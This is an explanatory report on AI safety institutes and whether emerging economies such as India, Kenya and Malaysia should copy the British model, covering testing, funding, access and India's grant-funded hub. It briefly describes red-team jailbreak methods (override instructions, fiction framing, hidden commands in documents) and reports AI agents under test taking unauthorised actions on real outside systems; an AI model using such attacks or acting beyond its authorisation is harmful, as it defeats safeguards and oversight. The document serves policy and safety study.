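# AI safety institutes in emerging economies: whether the existing model fits, and the alternatives

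## What AI safety institutes do and why their fit is disputed

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI, researches its risks and helps to set standards, usually without the power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments, nearly all in rich countries, now have one or plan one. Emerging economies, meaning low- and middle-income countries, have less money, fewer specialists and little influence over the companies that build the most capable models, so they have to decide whether the same kind of body would be worth its cost.

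*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes what the earliest institutes had in common. The British, American and Japanese institutes were all part of government, employed mainly technical staff and dealt only with the safety of advanced models, leaving the rest of AI policy to other departments. None could fine a company or block a product. Without rules to enforce, an institute can stay small, hire experts and avoid political fights, but it must rely on others to act on its findings. The European Union's AI Office is the exception among the early bodies because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as testing models.

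The institutes do research, develop standards and cooperate with others, and all three involve testing. In its research, the British institute had by 2024 tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology to someone with bad intentions, or act on their own in ways people would find hard to control. It had also tested how easily users could get round the models' safeguards. In their standards work, institutes turn tests like these into guidelines that companies and other governments can follow. Japan's institute matched its country's AI guidelines for business to the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Institutes also make agreements with developers for access to their models, exchange results with each other, and contribute to joint scientific reports.

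Few of the early institutes performed the full role, even in rich countries. Of the three in the first wave, only the British one had published substantial work on evaluations when Araujo and colleagues wrote. Japan's had ruled out doing its own research and development and planned to use other institutes' tests. Araujo and colleagues expected much the same of Canada and the EU, which lacked the staff, money and access to developers that Britain and the United States had. They also asked what a new institute would add, since most institutes run general tests unrelated to their own country, and each additional institute running them is likely to discover less. Limited resources and diminishing returns both count against copying the model directly in a poorer country.

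Access is the most fragile part of the design. The British institute tests companies' unreleased models because the companies let it, and it cannot make them strengthen a safeguard or delay a release. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that an institute that criticises a developer too loudly may also put later access at risk. Araujo and colleagues thought that belonging to government probably helped institutes get access, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks stricter rules later. That threat is much weaker coming from a government whose market the company could do without than from Washington.

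The model has also changed since 2024. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, interprets this as a turn towards narrower security concerns and away from AI's wider effects on society. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and competitiveness. It changed the name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. The institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices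 on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members would redouble their work on measurement. NIST (2026) openly stated that the American centre also aimed to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. A country copying the model in 2026 therefore has to choose between versions of it, and the American version exists partly to serve American industry.

### Two kinds of testing

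Much of the dispute is about what to test. Model evaluation means testing a model by itself, for dangerous abilities or for how well its safeguards hold. A tester might ask a new general-purpose model to break into a practice computer network, then see how much persuasion it takes to overcome a refusal. An audit of a deployed system independently examines an AI system in use, covering its data, its errors and its effects on people. An auditor might find that a shop's customer-service chatbot has been giving customers a refund policy that doesn't exist.

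The chatbot comes from Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which explains why good test results for a model are not enough to judge a system built on it. A fault that might show up in a general-purpose model as a made-up historical fact takes another form, and does another kind of damage, once a company has added its own documents, filters and software tools. A high score on a public benchmark reveals little about the fault in that new form. Catching it also takes different expertise. Someone testing a hiring tool has to know the local law on fair treatment, and testers in specialised fields need a professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, to judge the answers.

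AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* complains that testers have so far put more effort into models than into the systems that use them. It describes a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Auditing a system in use also requires cooperation from more people. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, argues that the evidence has to come from both the supplier and the bank, hospital or ministry that uses the system.

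For a poorer country the practical difference is large. What testers in London learn about a model's knowledge of chemistry is also true in Zambia, so Zambia gains little by repeating the test. The model's safeguards may not hold in Bemba, however, and Sengupta notes the worry that shared benchmarks miss such linguistic and cultural variety. Testers in London also have little reason to check how a Zambian bank's software scores loan applicants, so if Zambians want to know, someone else will have to examine that bank's software.

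In a related early criticism of the institutes, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that developers can game benchmarks, that these tests cover bias poorly, and that examining a model in isolation shows too little about its effects where people use it. Sengupta finds the same division in the meaning of "AI safety". Some use the term for unlikely but catastrophic events, such as a loss of human control, while many civil society groups and "Global South governments" use it for harms that people can already observe, such as discrimination, insecure work and breaches of privacy.

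Model evaluation matters to emerging economies too, though. Germany's plan for an institute drew wide attention during a public debate over whether criminals or hostile states could use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, to attack the country's financial system. Banks in Dhaka and Nairobi have reason to ask the same question. Rich countries are also divided over what an institute should study. Wählisch reports that Germany's digital industry association wants the new institute to study only the threats from frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment, healthcare and policing as well.

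### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The institutes developed alongside a series of international summits whose focus shifted. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, governments signed a declaration about the risks of frontier models, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the leading examples. The Seoul summit of May 2024 covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety, and ten countries and the EU agreed there to form the network of institutes. The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Participants received the first full International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, but the American vice-president, JD Vance, argued for putting growth ahead of safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement.

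New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in an emerging economy. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and safety had become one of seven areas of work. Ninety-two countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, whose commitments are voluntary. Shareef (2026) judges that South Asia had more declarations than institutions ten months later, in *South Asia’s smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year*.

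Araujo and colleagues had partly expected this. They called France's change of emphasis a possible "concerning detour", but thought a second wave of institutes whose remit included the benefits of AI might appeal to developing countries. They noted that people in India talked about AI first in connection with health, schools and farming. In September 2026, however, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

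### Who has an institute

In October 2024 every institute belonged to a high-income country or to the EU. The table follows Sengupta for the bodies that governments had set up or announced by the end of 2025. For later plans it uses *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) and *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (Xinhua, 2026).

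| Jurisdiction | Start or present state | Emerging economy? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | No |
| United States | November 2023 | No |
| Japan | February 2024 | No |
| European Union (AI Office) | May 2024 | No |
| Singapore | May 2024 | No |
| Canada | November 2024 | No |
| South Korea | November 2024 | No |
| India | January 2025 | Yes |
| France | January 2025 | No |
| Australia | November 2025 | No |
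| Germany | Decision in June 2026 | No |
| Malaysia | In development, November 2026 | Yes |
| Kenya | Member of the international network | Yes |

Kenya's status is unclear, since Wählisch counts it among the countries with an institute but Sengupta's table of the main ones leaves it out. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, and Kenya is the only emerging economy among them. India has an institute but is not on that list.

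Other governments, such as those of Rwanda and Namibia, have founded more general AI bodies that are not called safety institutes. Rwanda approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). Namibia opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute in September, structured around four gaps that its own assessment had found (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*).

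The term "emerging economies" covers countries in very different positions. India trains its own models, so an Indian institute can test models whose developers are subject to Indian law. Many other states only buy AI services from abroad or download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy freely. A state can test a downloaded model without any company's permission if it has enough computing power and skilled staff. If it buys a finished service from a foreign supplier, it may never get access to the model, but its government can still question the hospital or ministry that signed the contract and write conditions into the next one.

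States also differ in their ability to implement policy. Shareef describes Bhutan and the Maldives as countries that must govern AI they cannot afford to build alone. Pakistan is far larger, but the national AI policy its cabinet approved in July 2025 had stalled by February 2026.

### The answers on offer

The clearest advocates of copying the model are in India. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that a national institute would supply expertise, help prevent burdensome regulation and support India's role in global safety talks. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for one twenty months after the government had announced it, presumably because the existing body differs too much from the original model. It warns that other countries will otherwise define AI safety for the developing world.

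The Indian government chose to adapt the model instead, with a small hub that funds work elsewhere and an emphasis on Indian data and languages. Malaysia may also be adapting it. Its digital minister told parliament that the planned institute would develop testing methods and standards for every sector that needs them, which is a wider brief than the first institutes had.

Araujo and colleagues raise the possibility of regional institutes, especially for small countries. Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* favours regional blocs such as ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, because they act quickly enough to make rules effective, though rules are easier to share than laboratories. Some governments are also cooperating across regions. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 29 countries,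 including Brazil, ten African states and twelve Asian ones, agreed to found the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation. Its stated purpose is cooperation and governance, which need not include testing.

Many of the civil society groups that define safety in terms of present harms would instead audit deployed systems. Kashyap takes a similar position, asking governments to decide which records a bank or hospital must keep, what its supplier must disclose, and who responds when the system fails.

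Having no institute at all is seldom proposed outright, but the case for it follows from common objections to institutes. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* lists the objections that institutes duplicate the work of existing standards bodies and that a focus on safety may hold back innovation. A government that accepts either objection can leave AI safety to a general agency, as Rwanda may, or require testing by law, as Vietnam did in March 2026, and spend nothing on a specialist laboratory.

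## The British institute and how much of it a poorer country could copy

Britain founded its institute in 2023 because ministers thought governments understood AI too poorly to make good policy on it. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says the institute would study the most advanced systems, including open-source ones, and that its research would inform British and international policy. The institute now describes itself as the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. It is the fullest version of the model and probably the most expensive to copy.

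The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff, some of whom previously held senior posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In its October 2026 Budget, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) (about $161 million, as converted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same Budget allocated £500 million to frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That sum presumably includes the £120 million.

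The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a September 2026 deadline, lists salaries mostly between £65,000 and £145,000. About 40 to 50 per cent of each salary is a "technical allowance" on top of a civil-service base, and the jobs are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. Private companies still pay more, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The institute's page for applicants, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, also promises "ample compute" (computing power) but gives no figure.

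The institute began inside the science department. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the government would move it to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which would bring it even closer to the people who make decisions about AI.

### From access to a published result

Testing is simplest when a model's weights are public. The AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking skills of open and closed models. Its testers could download two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without asking for permission. They tested these and leading closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves, on cyber tasks. They then compared the open models' release dates with those of closed models that had performed about as well. The institute reported on its website that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind. Through most of 2025 the gap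 had been 6 to 10 months.

The institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and it might not publish the results. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had used it to identify risks in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute's red team, which attacks models as a criminal might, builds automated tools for breaking through safeguards. It reports what it finds to the developer, British officials and other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

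The red team has published several of its methods, but the public may never learn how a particular model performed. Wählisch notes that a company can cite the government's test in its own report on a model without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate.

The institute makes Inspect, its software for building and running tests, free to everyone, and several other national institutes already use it. A new team in Accra or Dhaka would not have to write its own testing software.

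### Which conditions a poorer country could meet

Money is less of an obstacle than the British figures suggest if the institute is small. Ten researchers on £105,000 each would cost about £1 million a year, plus pensions, offices and computers, and most middle-income governments or their donors could afford that. A hundred researchers would cost over £10 million a year in salaries alone, which only the larger emerging economies could easily justify while other ministries are short of money.

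Finding the ten people is harder. A researcher in Lagos who can do this work can also do it in London, because the British institute hires almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsors their visas. A Nigerian institute would therefore compete with a starting salary of £65,000 in London, and then with AI companies. It could offer interesting local problems and a chance to serve at home. It would probably also need an exemption from civil-service pay scales, as the British institute has, and this would be awkward to defend because a young programmer would then earn more than a permanent secretary.

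Computing power depends on what the institute wants to test. Running a downloaded model takes far less of it than training one, but the largest open-weight models still need expensive specialised chips, which are scarce in most of Africa. India is much better placed. By 2023 its National Supercomputing Mission had built 18 supercomputers, four of them among the world's 500 most powerful, according to Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*

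A government without such machines can rent them, or it can ask the developers for help, as Britain has. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. An institute that accepted credits on that scale would be heavily indebted to the companies it was supposed to examine.

Pre-release access is the condition a poorer country is least likely to meet. Even Britain depends on the developers' goodwill, and in 2026 that was not enough to guarantee access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September the White House asked both developers to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their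 own reviews. It wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The White House withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute regained access after 17 days. Britain is a close American ally with a hundred specialists whose findings the developers can use. A poorer country would also need permission from the company and, in effect, from Washington, but would have much less to offer either. India, which is in a stronger position than most, has also been seeking access.

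A country could get around this by testing open-weight models. On the institute's figures, a country that tested only open models would measure a new level of hacking skill 4 to 7 months after closed models had reached it. That is too late to warn about the closed models, but early enough to help against criminals who download the open ones. Those criminals get the models at the same time as the testers, and no company monitors how they use them.

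Secure facilities depend partly on the skill of the people running them. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at the British institute took unauthorised actions on real outside systems, so even an experienced team can find such tests hard to run safely. Wählisch recommends strict control of outside connections, continuous monitoring, clear limits on what an agent may do and independent review of serious incidents. A new institute could postpone most of this by starting with tests in which the model only answers questions and has no tools or internet connection. It would learn less about models' ability to hack, but it could still test safeguards.

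British ministers also assume that capable regulators already exist, and copying the institute would not create them. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding powers, the government said it was a research body and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), mentions the laws on data protection, competition and equality. A country whose data protection office has six employees or doesn't exist lacks a regulator that can act on the institute's findings.

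The MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain's voluntary approach needed a review (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Testing alone could not have prevented those images, because someone also needed the power to make the company act on the results.

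### What Germany has yet to settle

Germany found an institute difficult to design even though it has the money, the universities and the regulators. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create one. To avoid waiting for a permanent structure, the government started with what it calls a virtual institution, made up of existing capacity at the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy. Pralle and colleagues report that this "nucleus" was at work by early August.

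The German institute's mandate is still unsettled. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase with more subjects and staff, in which the institute would also assess AI's opportunities and share security findings with businesses and civil society. Outside proposals would add chemical, biological and nuclear risks and the loss of human control. Each addition requires a different kind of specialist, so a country that can afford only ten people has to limit its institute's subjects more strictly than Germany has.

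In Germany, the problem of pay is tied to the institute's legal form. Pralle and colleagues make a case for a GmbH, a limited company owned by the federal government, and connect that choice with salaries and financial flexibility. Britain solved the pay problem with an allowance and kept its institute inside government. Germany also has to choose between Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken, which all want to host the institute. It has not decided which authority could demand corrective action if the researchers found a serious threat. Wählisch thinks that without a formal process for acting on evaluations, the institute could do impressive research that has no effect.

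A poorer country could copy the nucleus, a small team drawn from existing agencies, more easily than any part of the British institute. Most governments already have some sort of cybersecurity office and a telecoms regulator, and three or four people from each could start work without a new law. German interest groups object to placing the institute so close to regulators, because they think developers will cooperate more readily with a clearly separate body. That is a good reason in Germany, where developers may well hand over unreleased models, but a much weaker one in a country that is unlikely to receive any. An institute there might do better working closely with an agency that can give orders.

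### Leaving frontier tests to others

If one good test can serve every country, a poorer government should let Britain do the testing and spend its own money on something else. This argument is strong, but some of its premises are sounder than others.

The British institute's approach assumes that a model behaves the same way everywhere. That is close to the truth for dangerous abilities but doubtful for safeguards, which may fail in languages that nobody on the London team speaks. A local team can fill this gap fairly cheaply, without early access to the model, by translating attacks that others have already developed, trying them on the public version and having native speakers judge the answers.

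The premise also fails when somebody changes the model. Abungu and colleagues point out that developers in countries such as India can fine-tune open models, which means training them further for their own purposes. Testing the original model reveals little about the altered version, which may have lost its safeguards. Only the government of the country where those developers work has authority over them, and it may be the only one to notice.

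Someone competent must also do the testing in time. Britain has a good record of this, though the 17 days without access show that a foreign government can interrupt its testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, who already have to deal with developers, ministers and international standards. Countries that depend on a single tester are affected by all of its problems.

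The results must then reach the countries that rely on them, and this is the weakest premise. The institute talks on its website about sharing findings with "allies", but it is unclear whether that includes a country like Bolivia. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further, saying he was opening up the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries to help make frontier models safe. The Prime Minister's Office has not said which countries qualify or whether they would see unpublished results. Burnham also wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that developers must be open about risks and let independent experts check them. That would help all countries, but most emerging economies are not G20 members and would have no vote on the details.

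A government that relies on other countries' tests still needs a few specialists who can understand the results and act on them, though far fewer than it would need to run the tests itself. Even when a full report shows that a new model can find flaws in a certain kind of banking software, someone has to understand the finding, know which local banks run that software, and warn them.

The last premise is that the money would achieve more if spent elsewhere. This is hard to dispute, since Araujo and colleagues expected diminishing returns from additional institutes.

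The counterargument is that poorer states are more exposed to frontier risks and so cannot leave them to others. This is plausible, because an AI-assisted attack on an electricity grid does more damage where there are few engineers to repair it, and an engineered disease spreads further where clinics are scarce. A government with no contacts at the AI companies will also wait longer for help. But much of this is inferred from general poverty, with little direct evidence about AI. It also doesn't apply equally everywhere, since a hacker has less to attack in a country whose power stations are barely computerised.

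Even if the claim is true, the exposed country would gain more from better defences and earlier warnings than from testing models itself, since measuring the same ability again would not protect its grid. If the claim is true, however, a British verdict on a model may be wrong for Bangladesh. How dangerous a model is depends on both what it can do and how well its potential victims can defend themselves, and testers in London have British victims in mind. If they conclude that a model's hacking skill is tolerable because British banks can cope, they have not established whether banks in Dhaka could. Bangladeshi specialists would have to assess that, and they could do so by examining the banks, without access to an unreleased model.

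Abungu and colleagues add a diplomatic reason for having experts. They argue that developing countries have often shaped international rules, for instance on climate change and on patents for medicines, and that their position on AI could decide whether strict safety rules succeed. Delegates who do not understand the tests are likely to endorse a text that others wrote.

### Advice from Delhi and from Encode Justice

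The most direct treatment of the question is *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a report by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. It compares the governance, purpose and work of existing and planned institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada, India, Brazil, Kenya and China. The researchers chose these jurisdictions to cover every region and its major countries, according to *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*, a page from the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, the German foundation that supported the work. The centre presented the report in New Delhi to about 100 people from government, industry, universities and civil society (Centre for Communication Governance, *Operationalising AI Safety*, 2025).

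The researchers concluded that the experience of existing institutes "may not be fully replicable", and shortage of money is only part of the reason. They worry that richer countries are turning from safety towards innovation, because a poorer country that did the same would give safety less attention while biased systems and low digital literacy were still harming its people. They also point out that poorer countries have few seats in international discussions of AI safety. This weakens their institutes directly and leaves them with less choice of partners.

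The centre recommends involving many groups in running an institute, pressing for more representation abroad and using scarce money and skills strategically. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a finance minister with £1 million should hire people who test models or people who inspect hospitals. The comparison is more persuasive as a warning that, if institutes in rich countries are changing their purpose every year or two, a country that copies one in 2026 may be copying a design that its creators are about to abandon.

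Encode Justice, a network of young campaigners on AI, is more confident about founding new institutes. Podar, Baffour and colleagues wrote its paper, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, just before the Paris summit of February 2025, with contributors from India, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Bangladesh and several other countries. They argued that without institutes, poorer countries would be open to unregulated AI and would have to accept standards written by others. They asked for a feasibility study within six months, a detailed plan with funding proposals within a year, and the first groundwork within two years, by early 2027.

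They address their demands to rich countries. Established institutes would write "localised adaptation blueprints", versions of their safety procedures that fit a partner country's laws, languages and equipment and that the country could introduce in stages. The institutes would also take in researchers from poorer countries as fellows, run joint projects with them, and agree in advance how to send experts if an AI system failed badly or somebody used one in an attack. The model for these partnerships is the Global Health Security Agenda, through which countries help one another prepare for epidemics.

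Much of the supporting argument concerns rules more than institutes. Podar and colleagues recall how companies in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weak environmental laws until governments agreed the Basel Convention, and they fear that AI companies will exploit weak regulation in the same way. The danger may be real, but an institute modelled on the British one could not prevent it. The convention made the waste trade harder by setting binding limits, whereas the institute would have no power to block anything.

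The campaigners' proposals on information are stronger, and address the weakest premise in the case for relying on others. They want the established institutes to send poorer governments full safety reports before a technology arrives in their countries, with enough time to respond. They also want joint evaluations of systems intended for poorer countries, because a medical model that works well in Europe may fail where different diseases are common. For both, Britain would need little more than staff time and the developers' permission to share its findings. The receiving government would need an office able to use the reports, but it could be much smaller than the institutes the campaigners propose.

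## India: a small government hub funding university projects

India could come closer than most emerging economies to copying the British institute, because it has supercomputers, strong technical universities and companies that train their own models. But it chose a smaller, looser structure after a 2024 debate held partly at Carnegie India, the New Delhi branch of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

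In June, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) made the case for an Indian institute in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*. They noted that safety was already the "seventh pillar" of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, and that work on Indian safety tools had begun. They expected companies to support an institute, partly because it might make Indian products easier to sell abroad.

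By September opinion had split. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Rudra Chaudhuri (2024), a former director of Carnegie India, described two camps among the officials, business people and campaigners he had talked to. Supporters wanted someone in government who could test and assess AI systems, because ministries often lacked the skills. They also thought other developing countries might follow India's example, which would stop rich countries from writing the global norms alone.

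The sceptics asked whether an institute would become another regulator, what it could add when several ministries already had their own views on AI rules, and whether India was considering it only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri found that many sceptics mistook the existing institutes for regulators, although of the early ones only the EU's AI Office could enforce anything. The question of what an institute could add is harder to dismiss, because ministries with firm views can easily ignore an adviser without powers.

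Chaudhuri instead proposed a centre that "does not even need to be called an institute". It would be based at a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects, with links to existing groups working on AI. It would have laboratories for people working on farming, water or health, and technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans. They would get cheap computing power and adapt open models using data from India and similar countries. Ministries would still make the rules.

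This would have reassured the sceptics, since such a centre would not give anyone orders. The proposal has much less detail on safety. Chaudhuri wanted the centre to meet the needs set out at Bletchley, but he didn't explain who would test a model there or what would happen if it failed. A centre that exists to help people build applications also has an obvious reason to be lenient with them.

Other supporters cared most about India's influence abroad. Participants in a discussion reported in Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* thought India had to join the international network of institutes promptly or miss chances to shape its standards. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* expressed hope that the new body would be a bridge between developed and developing nations. India now has an institute but has not yet joined the network.

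### How the hub and its spokes work

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute in January 2025, along with a supply of more than 18,000 specialised AI chips and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models). A small office funds partners, an arrangement that IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) calls a hub-and-spoke model. Like Chaudhuri's proposal, it relies on universities and private partners, but it is still called an institute and has no laboratories for foreign guests.

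The hub belongs to IndiaAI, the division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology that runs the whole Mission. IndiaAI's official description of the institute lists no director or board, so it is unclear who works at the hub apart from the division's own officials.

IndiaAI invited partners to apply in May 2025 and later extended the deadline from June to July. Universities, research bodies, government agencies, companies and start-ups could all apply if they had expertise in AI and the necessary equipment. Each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The hub assigns work to the cells based on their expertise and what they offered to do, and it can change the assignments as needs change. The government funds the work through grants, without hiring the people who do it.

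This arrangement avoids the pay problem that Britain and Germany have faced. A professor in Chennai can lead a cell and keep a university post, and no ministry has to justify a young programmer's salary. The cells can also start work without a new building or law.

However, academics also have to teach and publish, so a cell may have nobody free when a dangerous model comes out. Companies can also host cells, so a firm might help design the tests for AI products it sells. IndiaAI's summary of the terms excludes applicants with legal or regulatory problems but mentions no rule on conflicts of interest.

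The institute is formally responsible for "protecting Indian citizens from any harm from the use of AI". Its tools are research, benchmarks, guidelines, standards and training. Its published mandate does not give it the power to demand a model from a developer, inspect a hospital's software, fine anyone or delay a release. The British institute also lacks these powers, but it has persuaded developers to hand over their models.

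Its independence is also in doubt, because IndiaAI funds model development as well as safety research. By July 2026 the Mission had identified 20 proposals for Indian models, including two from the company Sarvam AI, according to Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), an exam-preparation site's summary of a government release. If a cell found that one of these models gave dangerous medical advice in Tamil, IndiaAI would have to publicise a fault in its own programme. Britain's institute also belongs to a government that wants AI companies to prosper, but it does not finance the models it tests.

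### What the grants pay for

The first funded projects are older than the institute. NDTV reported that in 2024 the IT ministry received more than 2,000 proposals for work on responsible AI and chose eight with the help of an expert committee. A second call opened in December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced the five winners in October 2025.

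The total in the July 2026 release is 13 (eight plus five), so the programme seems to have approved no further projects in the nine months after October 2025.

The table lists ten of the 13 projects. Its sources are the official announcement of the second round, Ease My Prep's summary and, for the first round, Business Standard's *Govt to set up data & AI labs; onboards 8 projects*. The IITs are the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading engineering universities.

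| Project | Who does the work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Saakshya | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Detecting deepfakes |
| AI Vishleshak | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic service | Detecting faked video and audio, and forged signatures |
| Voice deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Recognising faked voices in real time |
| Gender bias in farming models | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Measuring bias and sharing the benchmark |
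| Anvil | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Attacking language models to find their weaknesses |
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Making a trained model forget particular data |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Generating artificial data |
| Bias mitigation | NIT Raipur | Reducing bias in medical AI |
| Privacy-preserving learning | IIT Delhi | Training a model without pooling people's data |
| Explainable AI | DIAT | Explaining the decisions of security systems |

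Anvil comes closest to the British institute's work. Its builders are a private company and a public university of information technology. Lokmat Times describes it as a tool for assessing the safety of language models and other generative AI. It uses penetration testing, a cybersecurity method in which hired testers attack a system to find its weak points before criminals do.

Testers attack a language model mostly by writing prompts. They might tell the model to ignore its instructions, present a forbidden request as fiction, or hide a command in a document the model has to summarise. A testing tool sends many such prompts and records which ones work. Anvil's value will depend on what it adds to Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Attacks in Marathi or Kannada would be a useful addition, because few foreign testers could write them, but the announcement does not promise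 any.

In the project on farming models, Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation, and Karya, which pays people to produce language data, will measure gender bias in language models that give agricultural advice. An institute in London would be unlikely to look for this fault. A simple test would be to ask about the same failing crop twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and compare the answers. The model would fail if it told the man to buy a different seed and the woman to ask her husband.

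The two organisations will publish their benchmark as a "digital public good", free for others to use. A ministry in Bangladesh or Nepal could then use it to test its own farming chatbot, at least in the languages the country shares with India. Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued at an event described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* that organisations in developing countries can identify risks in real use that laboratory tests miss. The farming project is a fair example, though it still examines models more than the services built on them.

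AI Vishleshak has the most obvious user, since one of its two partners is a state forensic service. The researchers want a detector that still works when someone tries to fool it or when the material is unlike its training data. It is also supposed to explain its conclusions, which matters if a court has to rely on them.

Detectors like this are useful to police, banks and voters, but they examine content made with AI rather than test AI systems. Three of the five second-round projects are deepfake detectors, and most of the others in the table develop methods for building better AI. Only two of the ten, Anvil and the farming benchmark, clearly produce tests. The programme looks more like a research fund with an interest in safety than a testing body.

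A fund of this kind is also slow. Developers release new models every few weeks, but the second round took ten months just to choose its projects. This delay matters little for a benchmark on farming advice, which should stay useful for years, but a collection of attacks on models can be out of date by the time the grant arrives.

### The role set out in official policy

The IT ministry published its India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They rely largely on existing laws and sector regulators, so there is no general AI law for an institute to enforce. According to *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the AI chapter of the government's annual Economic Survey, the guidelines call for the institute to analyse emerging risks, find possible gaps in regulation, coordinate work on safety and run training programmes.

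The ministry also proposed an AI Governance Group, with a technical committee to assist it. Under this plan, a finding would have to pass from a cell to the hub, then to the governance group or a ministry, and then to a regulator before anyone had to change anything. India has such regulators, including a central bank that supervises lenders closely, but the same guidelines would achieve less in a country where nobody supervises lenders.

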